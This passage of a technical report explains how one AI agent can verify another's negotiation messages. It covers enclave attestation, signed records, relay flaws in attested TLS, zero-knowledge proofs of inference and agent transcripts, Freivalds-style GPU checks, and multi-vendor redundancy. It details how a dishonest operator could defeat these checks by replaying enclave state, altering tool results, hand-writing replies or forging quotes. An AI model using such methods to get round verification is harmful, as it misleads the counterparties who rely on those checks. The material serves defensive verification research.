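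A proof of inference doesn't identify the sender. Anyone with Qwen's public weights, including A, could prove what the model replies to this conversation. B could therefore deny making the offer, or A could present one acceptance as two orders.

### From a quote to a signed offer

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a way for customers to check their AI bills. One part of it would also suit A and B, because it links each output of an enclave to the enclave's attestation:

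1. A sends a fresh random number, n.
2. The enclave creates a signing key and keeps the secret half inside. The quote ties the public half to n, the software measurement and a description of the model and its settings.
3. For each message, the enclave signs a record with that key.
4. A checks the signature against the public key in the quote.

Apart from a label for its type, the record for message j is

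zⱼ = (h, μ, d, xⱼ, yⱼ, sⱼ, sⱼ₊₁)

where h is the hash of the quote, μ the measurement, d the hash of the description, xⱼ the input and yⱼ the output. The last two entries are hashes of the enclave's state before and after the message. Each record has to start from the state in which the previous one ended.

For the negotiation, B's final record could contain the following:

| Part of the record | Content in this deal | What B could do without it |
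|---|---|---|
| Deal number and A's nonce | Values that A chose for this order only | Reuse an acceptance from an earlier order |
| Hash of the quote | The quote that passed A's checks | Sign with a key from another machine |
| Full input | B's instructions, or a commitment to them, and every earlier message | Slip in an extra instruction before the last reply |
| Exact reply | "We offer 400 boxes for $5,000, delivered by 3 March. If we are late, we refund 10%." | Change "10%" to "5%" after the model has written it |
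| Exact tool call | The order form that B's model submits, with the same four figures | Promise 10% in the text and enter 5% in the form |
| Position | B's eighth message, with the hash of the record before it | Drop, repeat or reorder messages |

The seller's ordinary business key should also sign the record. The enclave's key identifies a machine and its software, but a stranger's copy of Qwen could pass the same checks without any authority to sell paper. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) likewise recommends using attestation in addition to ordinary authentication, not instead of it.

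Signing each record separately doesn't prevent double counting. Du and colleagues describe a broker that replaces one genuine receipt with a copy of another, so that every receipt on the bill is valid but the customer pays for one call twice. Their auditor therefore matches accepted calls and receipts one to one. A should similarly keep a list of used deal numbers and accept each number only once.

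B's operator could also save a copy of the enclave's state, let the model make an offer, then restore the copy and try again. The restored enclave would have no record of the first attempt. Du and colleagues rely on a separate mechanism to track the latest state. A can do part of this itself by rejecting any record that doesn't follow the last one it received. But A can't detect offers that B generated and never sent, so the sampling rule has to make every attempt produce the same offer.

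A proof of inference has no enclave key, so the seller's business key can sign a hash of the whole statement instead. Sable's proof already covers the exact prompt and reply, so A can put the deal number and nonce in its first message. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that similarly prevents an agent from reusing an old proof for a new request.

In tests with five models, Du and colleagues' full billing system added only 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request when the provider signed its receipts with an ordinary key. Their auditor rejected all 1,600 attack queries they tried, even though the queries had valid signatures.

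An enclave can also change after A has checked it. Mihalcea's draft therefore calls for fresh evidence just before an AI agent does something with serious consequences, such as starting a payment. A could ask for a new quote with a new nonce before accepting B's final offer. This shortens the period in which B could tamper with the machine, but some time always passes between the check and the act.

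### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

Many systems attach the attestation to the connection instead of to each message. They build on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on secret keys and the server normally presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds a quote, which should assure the client that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

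Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) showed in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* that a client can accept a genuine quote and still be connected to the wrong machine. They used ProVerif, a program like Tamarin, to examine seven ways of tying the quote to the connection during the handshake, and all seven allowed relay attacks. If the quote contains only the client's nonce, an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave, as B did with its two servers. Adding the server's public key helps only while the matching secret key stays inside the enclave.

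This happens because the enclave produces its quote before the client has authenticated the server and before either side can derive the keys that will encrypt the actual messages. The quote therefore can't refer to those keys.

The finding is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697. The entry formally covers only Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the weakness affects versions from 0.4.0 on both Intel and AMD hardware and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet found the same weakness in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and a system at Meta. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles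 AI requests for WhatsApp.

This is more serious the more easily the enclave's short-lived connection key can leak. In the catalogue entry, an attacker must first extract the key through physical access or an attack on the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organizations vouch for their machines, assumes that such a leak takes a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, pointing out that weak random numbers or faulty software could also expose the key. On either view, A has reason to worry if B's owner keeps the server in its office, because the owner then has physical access to it.

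A connection can also reach a genuine enclave that belongs to someone else. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, traced this diversion to designs that send the quote in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client then learns which software is running but not whose server it is. *TEE Anchor* treats diversion as a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. That standard may be enough for a customer who wants privacy, but A also needs to know that the machine acts for the seller.

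In response, the maintainers of the Consortium's test code archived it in July 2026, and a draft of one proposed standard was withdrawn the same month. In September, Privasys, another affected developer, moved its attestation to after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable and urged all developers to make the same change. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026), a competing proposal that Sardar helped write, also exchanges the evidence after the handshake. But Sardar and colleagues aren't the only source for the weakness, since Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have all published security advisories about it.

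No standard is ready yet, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet technical standards, has a working group on attested connections. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists one adopted document as of September 2026, the statement of goals that Mihalcea edits. That statement calls for evidence tied to both the connection and the machine's identity. Several competing drafts propose protocols to meet those goals, including one that still attests during the handshake. Outside the group, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the quote to a one-time public value the server sends in the current handshake, and attests that value only if it belongs to an active connection on the same machine.

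Until developers settle on a design, A is safer checking signatures on messages than relying on an attested connection. In the two-server trick, the misleading model's messages would lack the enclave's signature. Anyone who stole the signing key could still forge signatures, so the image that A's auditor reads should never let that key leave the enclave.

### What the model could have written and what it did write

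B's owner could type a sentence by hand, such as "If we are late, we refund 5%", and run Qwen over it to get a consistent record of internal values. That record would show what Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability, meaning that some run of the model is consistent with the text. Generation authenticity is the stronger property that the model's own sampling procedure chose the words.

Checking that every token was reasonably likely is not enough either. If two tokens are plausible at each of 20 positions, B can choose among more than a million sentences that Qwen could have written and send the one that suits the seller best.

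A committed sampling rule removes most of that choice. If the model uses integer arithmetic, and either greedy decoding or a seed that B can't choose, each input has exactly one valid reply. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic and the 98% match rate mentioned earlier, B could still pick a different token in up to ten places in a 512-token message, but those places would rarely include the size of a refund.

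The rule must also cover the input. Even under greedy decoding, B could reword its hidden instructions a hundred times, get many different replies, and send the best one. B therefore has to commit to its instructions before it sees A's nonce or first offer.

A proof shows that the text is the committed model's reply to this input, whether B ran the model before or after sending the text. An enclave's record shows that a particular machine ran the model and produced the text, if the hardware is sound. Either is enough for the refund clause, because A mainly wants to know that nobody changed the figure.

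### Proving an agent's whole transcript

An agent's replies also depend on what its tools return. Before it promises delivery, B's model might query the warehouse and get the answer "40 boxes in stock". If B's owner changes this to "400" before the model reads it, the model runs correctly but makes a false promise, and a proof of that reply is still valid.

Wang and colleagues designed zkAgent to detect this kind of tampering. One proof covers everything the model wrote over several steps, using the single pass over finished text described earlier. Each tool result in the transcript must also come with one of two kinds of proof of its origin.

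zkAgent uses zkTLS for data from websites. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains that the agent records its encrypted connection to the site, then proves that the site's certificate was valid and that the site's response contained certain data. The proof hides the rest of the response and the connection's keys. For tools that run as programs, such as a price calculator, zkAgent uses a zkVM, which proves that a given program produced a given result.

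zkAgent proved a 512-token GPT-2 transcript in about three and a half minutes, or 0.40 seconds per token, and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent's proving is 767 times as fast as that of zkGPT, which would need about 44 hours to prove the transcript and 73 minutes to check it. Much of the gain comes from making one proof for the whole transcript instead of one for each token. On a real run of a coding assistant, zkAgent took 99.74 seconds to prove the whole transcript and 0.28 seconds to check it. Its rounding method also works for every input, so an honest provider never has to abort, as it occasionally might with Sable.

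Qwen2.5-32B has more than 200 times as many weights as GPT-2, so these figures don't show how zkAgent would perform on B's model. Sable can handle B's model, but it treats a tool result as part of the prompt and provides no evidence of where the result came from. Nobody has yet published a test that combines a model of Qwen's size with proofs of its tool results.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects that proofs that take minutes per query are too slow for personal agents that must respond within a second. This objection is weaker for a negotiation, where the proof can arrive after the message.

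### Running the whole agent in an enclave

The alternative is to put the agent program in the enclave along with the model. If the enclave contains only the model, B's ordinary software still carries text between the model and its tools, and could alter that text in either direction. CORDE, Shiina and colleagues' system, runs the model server, the program that makes the tool calls, and the code that handles saved conversations inside the enclave. A can then read the attested code to confirm that it passes each tool result to the model unchanged.

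CORDE's log of outgoing requests is far faster than zkAgent, adding 0.44% to the time for a task on top of the usual slowdown from confidential mode. A dishonest provider could write to one log and show users another. CORDE prevents this by fixing the log's public key when the service starts and reporting it to users over attested TLS. This protection therefore depends on a sound link between the attestation quote and the TLS connection.

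The enclave also requires more trust than zkAgent. Its auditor has to read the whole agent program, whereas zkAgent's auditor reads the verifier and the programs behind the tool proofs. The enclave's evidence is only as trustworthy as the hardware and its custodian.

### False tool results and human prompts

Neither method shows that a tool's output is true. A zkTLS proof can establish that the warehouse's website returned "400 boxes in stock", but not that the boxes exist. If B's owner runs the website, the owner can publish any number. A should give more weight to results from a source that the seller doesn't control, such as the delivery company. The model can also make a false promise without using any tool. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* notes that a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood, which would pass the cryptographic check.

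Neither method rules out that a human chose the words. B's owner could write an offer by hand and put it in the prompt after "Reply with exactly this sentence". Qwen would probably comply, and the signature, the proof and the sampling check would all be valid. A would notice if it could read the full input. If the instructions are secret, an early commitment to them at least stops the owner from rewriting them in response to A's bids.

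The owner could still take part through a tool. B's model might consult a "pricing service" before each offer, and that service could be a person typing the next sentence. zkAgent would prove that the answer came from the pricing service, and CORDE would log the request to it, but A would have to ask who runs the service.

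## Combining enclaves, proofs and several vendors

An attestation fails if someone tampers with the machine, and a proof of inference fails if the program that checks it has a serious bug. Agent A could therefore ask agent B for both. How much this helps depends on A's rule for accepting a message and on whether a single event could defeat both kinds of evidence.

If A accepts a message only when the attestation and the proof both pass, B's owner has to defeat both. If A accepts either one, the owner only has to defeat whichever is easier, so accepting either is less safe than always requiring the stronger one. For example, an owner who has extracted an attestation key from the server in the office would send a forged attestation and no proof.

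Suppose B's owner has a 5% chance of being able to defeat each kind of evidence. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one kind fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.25%. The middle column below assumes that one event with a 2% chance would defeat both, and that separate causes bring the total for each kind of evidence up to 5%.

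| What the owner must defeat | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 9.75% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Both | 0.25% | 2.1% | 5% |

An attestation and a proof share few causes of failure, but even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit of asking for both. For example, both refer to weights that A has hashed or converted on its own computer, so malware there could make A accept the wrong model in both checks.

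Both kinds of evidence also have to be about the same reply, so B would have to run Sable's integer version inside the enclave. Even then, Sable's proof doesn't cover some claims, such as where a tool result came from, so only one kind of evidence would support them.

The stricter rule, which requires both kinds of evidence, blocks more honest deals. If an honest B fails to produce each kind 5% of the time, perhaps because a certificate has expired or the prover has run out of memory, and these failures are independent, the rule blocks 9.75% of honest deals.

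### Why two chip makers can be worse than one

B's server already contains chips from two makers, an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but they don't give A two independent checks. The processor's enclave loads the software and sends data to the GPU, which does the arithmetic, so a flaw in either can change the reply. If each fails 5% of the time, at least one fails 9.75% of the time. A third component with the same failure rate, such as the switches that connect several GPUs, would raise this to 14.3%.

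Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel quotes, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. NVIDIA's signature was valid, but the GPU that produced it was not running the workload.

### A small enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

A shorter chain would be safer. If the processor's enclave could check the GPU's arithmetic, A would not have to trust the GPU, and B could use a GPU without a confidential mode. But a processor is far slower than a GPU, so checking a result has to take much less work than computing it. Freivalds' check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, meets this requirement for matrix multiplication. It is the shortcut that *Maverick* adapts.

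Take the matrices from the sumcheck example. The enclave asks the GPU for M × N, and the GPU returns T:

```
M = | 1  2 |     N = | 5  6 |     T = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The enclave picks a secret random vector, say s = (1, 4). It computes N × s = (29, 39) and then M × (29, 39) = (107, 243). It then computes T × s, which is also (107, 243), so T passes.

If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, T × s would have been (107, 247), and the enclave would have rejected it. The check would have missed this error only if the second number in s had been 0. In general, if the enclave draws each number in s from a set of |S| field elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the check k times with fresh vectors reduces this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ.

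The GPU must not receive s before it returns its answer. If it had s = (1, 4), it could change the second row of T from (43, 50) to (47, 49) undetected, because 47 + 4 × 49 is also 243.

For n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³. With n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion. The GPU does no extra work, unlike a prover. The enclave must hold both matrices, so it has to keep the model's weights.

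The saving is smaller in practice if the software runs the check inefficiently. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes precise rules for when a chip's arithmetic counts as correct, includes measurements of Freivalds' check on three hardware platforms. Ten repetitions, run one vector at a time, took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication for small matrices and still added 3 to 12% to the multiplication time for matrices with at least 16,384 rows. The remedy was to combine the ten vectors into one narrow matrix, so the chip performs three multiplications instead of thirty.

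### Slalom, the origin of the method

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) was the first to split a neural network this way between an enclave and an untrusted GPU. Intel's enclaves then had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and an unprotected GPU ran the same networks at least 50 times as fast. Slalom ran all the matrix multiplications on the GPU and the remaining steps in the enclave. For VGG16, an image-recognition network, the enclave steps were about 1.5% of the computation.

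When the input is a single vector, as it is whenever a language model generates one token, computing N × s takes as much work as the multiplication that the enclave is meant to avoid. But a model's weights don't change between inputs, so Slalom computes N × s once, in advance. If N holds the weights and the input is (1, 2), the GPU should return (19, 22). The enclave computes 19 + 4 × 22 = 107, then uses the stored N × s, which is (29, 39), to compute 29 + 2 × 39 = 107. This takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output. The enclave can also store these short vectors instead of the weights, which reduced the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36.

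Reusing the secret s makes cheating easier. Tramèr and Boneh show that n checks with the same secret raise the probability of a false pass by a factor of at most n. Slalom's arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo 2²⁴ − 3, so the probability of a false pass in one check can be as low as 1 in 17 million. Qwen2.5-32B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 64 layers, so a 4,096-token text would need about 1.8 million checks. The bound on the total probability of a false pass would be about 11%, which is far too high. Checking everything with two independent secrets would reduce the bound to less than 1 in 100 million. As *Maverick* notes, a reused secret also leaks over repeated queries, so the enclave has to replace it from time to time.

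Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running everything in the enclave, and rounding to whole numbers reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Slalom can also hide the customer's data by adding a random vector to each input before the GPU sees it, then subtracting the vector's effect from the result. With this protection, it processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as the enclave alone. The enclave has to prepare a new random vector for every multiplication, which takes as much work as the multiplication itself, so the protection suits a service with idle time between requests to prepare them.

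### Extending the check to attention

Language models are harder to split because attention multiplies two matrices, neither of which is fixed in advance, and produces large results. A 6,000-token prompt gives each attention head (one of many parallel copies of the step) a table of 36 million scores. In a design like Slalom's, the GPU sends the scores to the enclave, waits for it to compute softmax, and receives the whole table back.

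*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that also leaves the exponentials in softmax to the GPU. The GPU continues with the next multiplication while the enclave checks earlier results. This requires two new checks.

One method adapts Freivalds' check to floating-point calculations, whose results may not match exactly. The enclave draws the entries of the random vector s from a normal distribution and accepts small differences. Chen and colleagues set the permitted difference at twice the largest they saw in honest runs.

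The other check covers the exponentials and uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose two scores are 2 and 3, so the GPU should return e² ≈ 7.39 and e³ ≈ 20.09. The enclave has a secret whole number for each position, say 4 and 1. It raises 7.39 to the fourth power, multiplies by 20.09 and takes the logarithm, which should be 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. If the GPU doubled the first exponential and halved the second, their product would stay the same, but the enclave's logarithm would be about 13.1. The enclave computes one logarithm for each row of the table instead of one exponential for each entry.

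The tests used an Intel enclave and an NVIDIA H20 with four models of 3 to 14 billion weights:

| Measurement | Compared with the Slalom-style split | Compared with running everything in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.6 to 3.4 times faster | 3.1 to 5.2 times faster |
| Time per token, 10,000-token reply | 3.9 to 5.4 times faster | 2.2 to 3.2 times faster |

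For long replies, the older split between enclave and GPU was slower than not using the GPU. VeriAttn avoids this partly by having the enclave handle some of the stored values for earlier tokens when they no longer fit in the GPU's memory, instead of sending them all to the GPU for every new token.

These gains are over slow alternatives. Chen and colleagues did not compare VeriAttn with a confidential GPU, which loses only about a tenth of its speed with ordinary software, so B would probably get slower replies from VeriAttn than from its H100. They also report that zkLLM takes about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn, but Sable is far faster than zkLLM, so VeriAttn's lead over the newest proofs is probably much smaller.

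To test whether the checks catch errors, the researchers changed random entries in the GPU's results by about 1%. VeriAttn detected all 1,000 corrupted runs for each type of check and rejected none of the 1,000 honest ones. A dishonest operator would instead look for many tiny changes within the permitted difference, which could alter the output where the model is nearly undecided between two words. The checks should catch any larger change because, unlike sampled proofs, they cover the whole computation.

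With VeriAttn, A no longer has to trust NVIDIA, which reduces the chance of failure from 9.75% to 5% in the arithmetic above. VeriAttn doesn't hide the weights or the prompt from the GPU. A also still depends on the processor's enclave, which holds the secret vectors, and therefore on whoever has custody of the server.

The trusted part can also be a GPU. *Maverick* describes a data centre in which one trusted GPU, such as a confidential one, gives most of its multiplications to an ordinary GPU beside it and checks the answers. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B on H200s, the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token. This excludes the time it spends beforehand preparing the random masks that hide the prompt. The design requires trusting NVIDIA again, but a provider could serve more customers with each confidential GPU.

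### Attestation first, proofs later

An attestation arrives with the reply, but a proof takes a minute or more, so A could act on the attestation at once and treat the message as final only after further checks. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type for AI services that settle payments on a blockchain. A rollup does its work outside the blockchain and posts only the results there. "Optimistic" means the system accepts a result unless somebody successfully challenges it.

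1. The provider runs the model in an enclave on an H100 and publishes the reply with an attestation. The customer accepts it provisionally after about half a second.
2. A challenge period begins. Similar systems typically allow seven days. Anyone can run the model again and post a deposit to dispute the reply. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single operation, as in refereed delegation.
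3. A random draw selects about 1% of the work for a zero-knowledge proof. A provider that can't produce a valid proof loses its deposit.

Somebody who stole an attestation key could pass step 1, but could not make a false reply survive a proof or an honest re-execution. If ρ is the chance of a random proof and w is the chance that a watcher notices the fraud, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − w)

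With ρ = 1% and w = 50%, this is 50.5%. With no watchers it is 1%, so nearly all of the 50.5% depends on them. But the design makes their task difficult, because they need a customer's question to run the model again, and customers encrypt their questions so that only the enclave can read them. A watcher could check the answer to a private question only if the customer revealed the question.

Chan and colleagues report a cost of $0.07 per query, an average delay of 0.8 seconds and 99% of the throughput of an ordinary central service. They simulated the H100s, using NVIDIA's published figures for the slowdown, and did not run the system on real confidential GPUs.

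The $0.07 consists of $0.05 for publishing the data on Ethereum and $0.02 for checking the attestation's signature. It excludes the computation and the random proofs. Checking one proof on the blockchain costs $45 in the same table, so proving 1% of queries would add $0.45 to the average and raise the total to about $0.52.

The average delay has the same problem. According to the paper, a proof for a model with 7 billion weights takes more than 1,200 seconds. If one reply in a hundred waits that long, the average is at least 12 seconds. A delay of 0.8 seconds is plausible for the other 99 replies, or for provisional acceptance alone. The throughput figure is also too high, because the assumed slowdown of 15 to 20% in confidential mode would by itself reduce throughput to 80 to 87%.

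The published procedure also checks less than 1% of replies. It draws at random once per batch to decide whether to check that batch, then proves only one reply from each batch chosen. With 100 replies in a batch, each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. Proving so few replies would fit the reported overhead but would hardly deter cheating.

The idea has become more practical since 2025 because proofs are now much faster, and A and B don't need a blockchain to use it.

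A can demand a proof for every important message. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar policy, with no proof for a one-cent query and a proof for every $1,000 trade. A could rely on B's attestations while negotiating, then wait about two minutes for a proof of the final offer before paying a deposit. If A paid first and the proof then failed, A would learn of the problem only after losing the money. B would have to serve the integer model throughout, or an honest reply might not match its proof.

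### The same job on two vendors' hardware

Vendors reduce each other's risk only if they work in parallel. B could run the same conversation on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and A would accept a reply only if both gave the same one. The benefit depends on what the machines have in common. With a 5% chance of failure for each maker and no other shared causes, the chance that a false reply passes is as follows:

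| Set-up | Chance that a false reply passes |
|---|---|
| One machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA confidential GPU | 9.75% |
| An Intel and an AMD machine, both with NVIDIA confidential GPUs | 5.2% |
| An Intel and an AMD machine, with attested accelerators from two different makers | 0.95% |
| An Intel and an AMD enclave, each checking an untrusted GPU | 0.25% |

In the second row, NVIDIA is still a single point of failure. Replacing one of the GPUs is difficult because few other accelerators can attest. Song wrote in November 2026 that attestation depends on specific confidential GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A buyer who wants two independent accelerators may therefore do better with the arrangement in the last row. VeriAttn's checks should work with any GPU, although Chen and colleagues tested them on only one, made by NVIDIA.

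Intel and AMD chips also share weaknesses. The physical attack by Chuang and colleagues worked on both because both encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. If B's owner keeps the two machines in one office, the owner has physical access to both and could attack both, whichever chips they contain. Two machines in data centres owned by different companies would be much harder to attack together. The machines should also run separately written serving software, since a bug in vLLM would affect both if they both ran it.

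Running the model twice costs much less than proving a run cryptographically. A second run of Solberg's 4,096-token test would add about 0.15 cents, assuming ordinary confidential-mode overhead. Keeping the two runs independent mostly takes organisational work, because B needs contracts with two hosts and A has to examine two software images.

Different chips round differently, so the two machines must either run an integer model or split the work, with one writing the reply and the other scoring it with Token-DiFR. If the machines still disagree, A knows that something is wrong but not which machine to trust. With three machines and a majority vote, a cheat has to defeat at least two, which has a probability of 0.7% if the chance of defeating each one is 5%. The deal can also go ahead if one machine breaks.

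More vendors also mean more code on A's side. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that every type of enclave has its own evidence format, and that cloud companies add their own wrapping. Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, treats Intel and AMD machines inside and outside Microsoft's cloud as four separate platforms. Each platform needs a plugin that reads data that may come from an attacker, and a bug in any one plugin can compromise the results for all the platforms.

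TrustMee's remedy is to have the evidence name a small program that can check it. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox, so that it can't affect anything else, and records its hash and signer. A would have to compare that hash with a list of approved hashes, because B could otherwise supply a program that approves everything. The sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD evidence when the verifier used its own fast cryptography. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built checking programs for Intel and AMD processors, but not for GPUs.

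### Dividing a secret among mixed enclaves

Parallel machines make a false reply less likely but put secrets at greater risk. If both hosts hold the seller's lowest price, breaking either enclave reveals it. If each enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 9.75%. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting a secret into pieces, so that someone who obtains only a few of them learns nothing about it. The messaging service Signal already spreads users' account-recovery secrets across Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves.

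*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this to services that run for years. A committee of 3t + 1 enclaves holds each secret in pieces and tolerates up to t compromised members. Any t + 1 pieces can recover a secret, but t pieces reveal nothing about it. The members also vote on every change to the committee. When a manufacturer announces that a version of its enclave is unsafe, they remove the affected machines and replace everyone's pieces with new ones, so a thief can't combine pieces stolen before the replacement with pieces stolen after it.

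This works only if one flaw can't compromise more than t members. Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different types of enclave are unrelated, and they limit how many members may use the same type. Their test committees show how hard that limit is to meet. In the smaller committee, one of the four members could fail (t = 1), but two used Intel's TDX. In the larger one, two of the seven could fail (t = 2), but three used TDX. A single flaw in TDX could therefore have compromised more than t members in either committee.

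No arrangement of three enclave types can avoid this, because at least one type will always have t + 1 or more of the 3t + 1 members. Xu and colleagues count different versions of one technology as separate implementations, which makes the limit easier to meet on paper, but versions from the same maker often share parts. Both test committees also included Intel's older SGX enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues found that SGX and TDX attestation depend on the same Intel program. Three of the four members in the smaller committee could therefore have failed together, while the fourth used a processor from the Chinese company Hygon.

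TeeDAO protects stored secrets and joint decisions, but it doesn't show which model wrote a message. In tests, the mixed committee of four wrote about 25,000 small records per second. The members could also compute on divided data without reassembling it, and TeeDAO added less than 18% to the normal time for such joint computation. The tasks included encryption, route-finding and small machine-learning models, but none used a language model or a GPU. Joint computation of this kind would currently be far too slow for Qwen2.5-32B.

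Such a committee could still support the deal with B. Its members could each hold a share of an auditor's signing key and add their part of a signature only after checking B's attestation or proof for themselves. Breaking one enclave would then not be enough to approve a false reply.

### Adding a separate security chip

*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines an AMD enclave with a trusted platform module, a security chip that records the host's software before the enclave starts. The AMD processor measures what the enclave loads at launch. The enclave also contains a version of the chip's functions, which records the programs that run there later, because launch measurements miss them.

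The chip signs one report that contains the processor's report, so nobody can pair a good report from one machine with a good report from another. Producing the combined report took 19 milliseconds, compared with 25 for two separate reports. The prototype ran on a server processor without a GPU, and Shang and colleagues did not test a language model.

CCxTrust is meant for an organisation that wants to rely less on chip makers when it checks its own machines. The organisation runs a certificate authority that approves each machine when it joins, and later checks can skip AMD's certificate chain. In the negotiation, B's owner would run the authority, so A would be trusting a certificate from the party it wants to check, unless an independent auditor ran the authority instead.

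The extra chip also doesn't solve the problem of custody. Shang and colleagues assume that an attacker with access to the memory connections can't decrypt the data on them, but ten months later Chuang and colleagues used such access to extract signing keys from an AMD enclave. A forger who holds the server would still have to get the security chip to sign false measurements, but the owner controls the software that reports measurements to the chip. A second chip helps most when someone other than the owner has custody of both.
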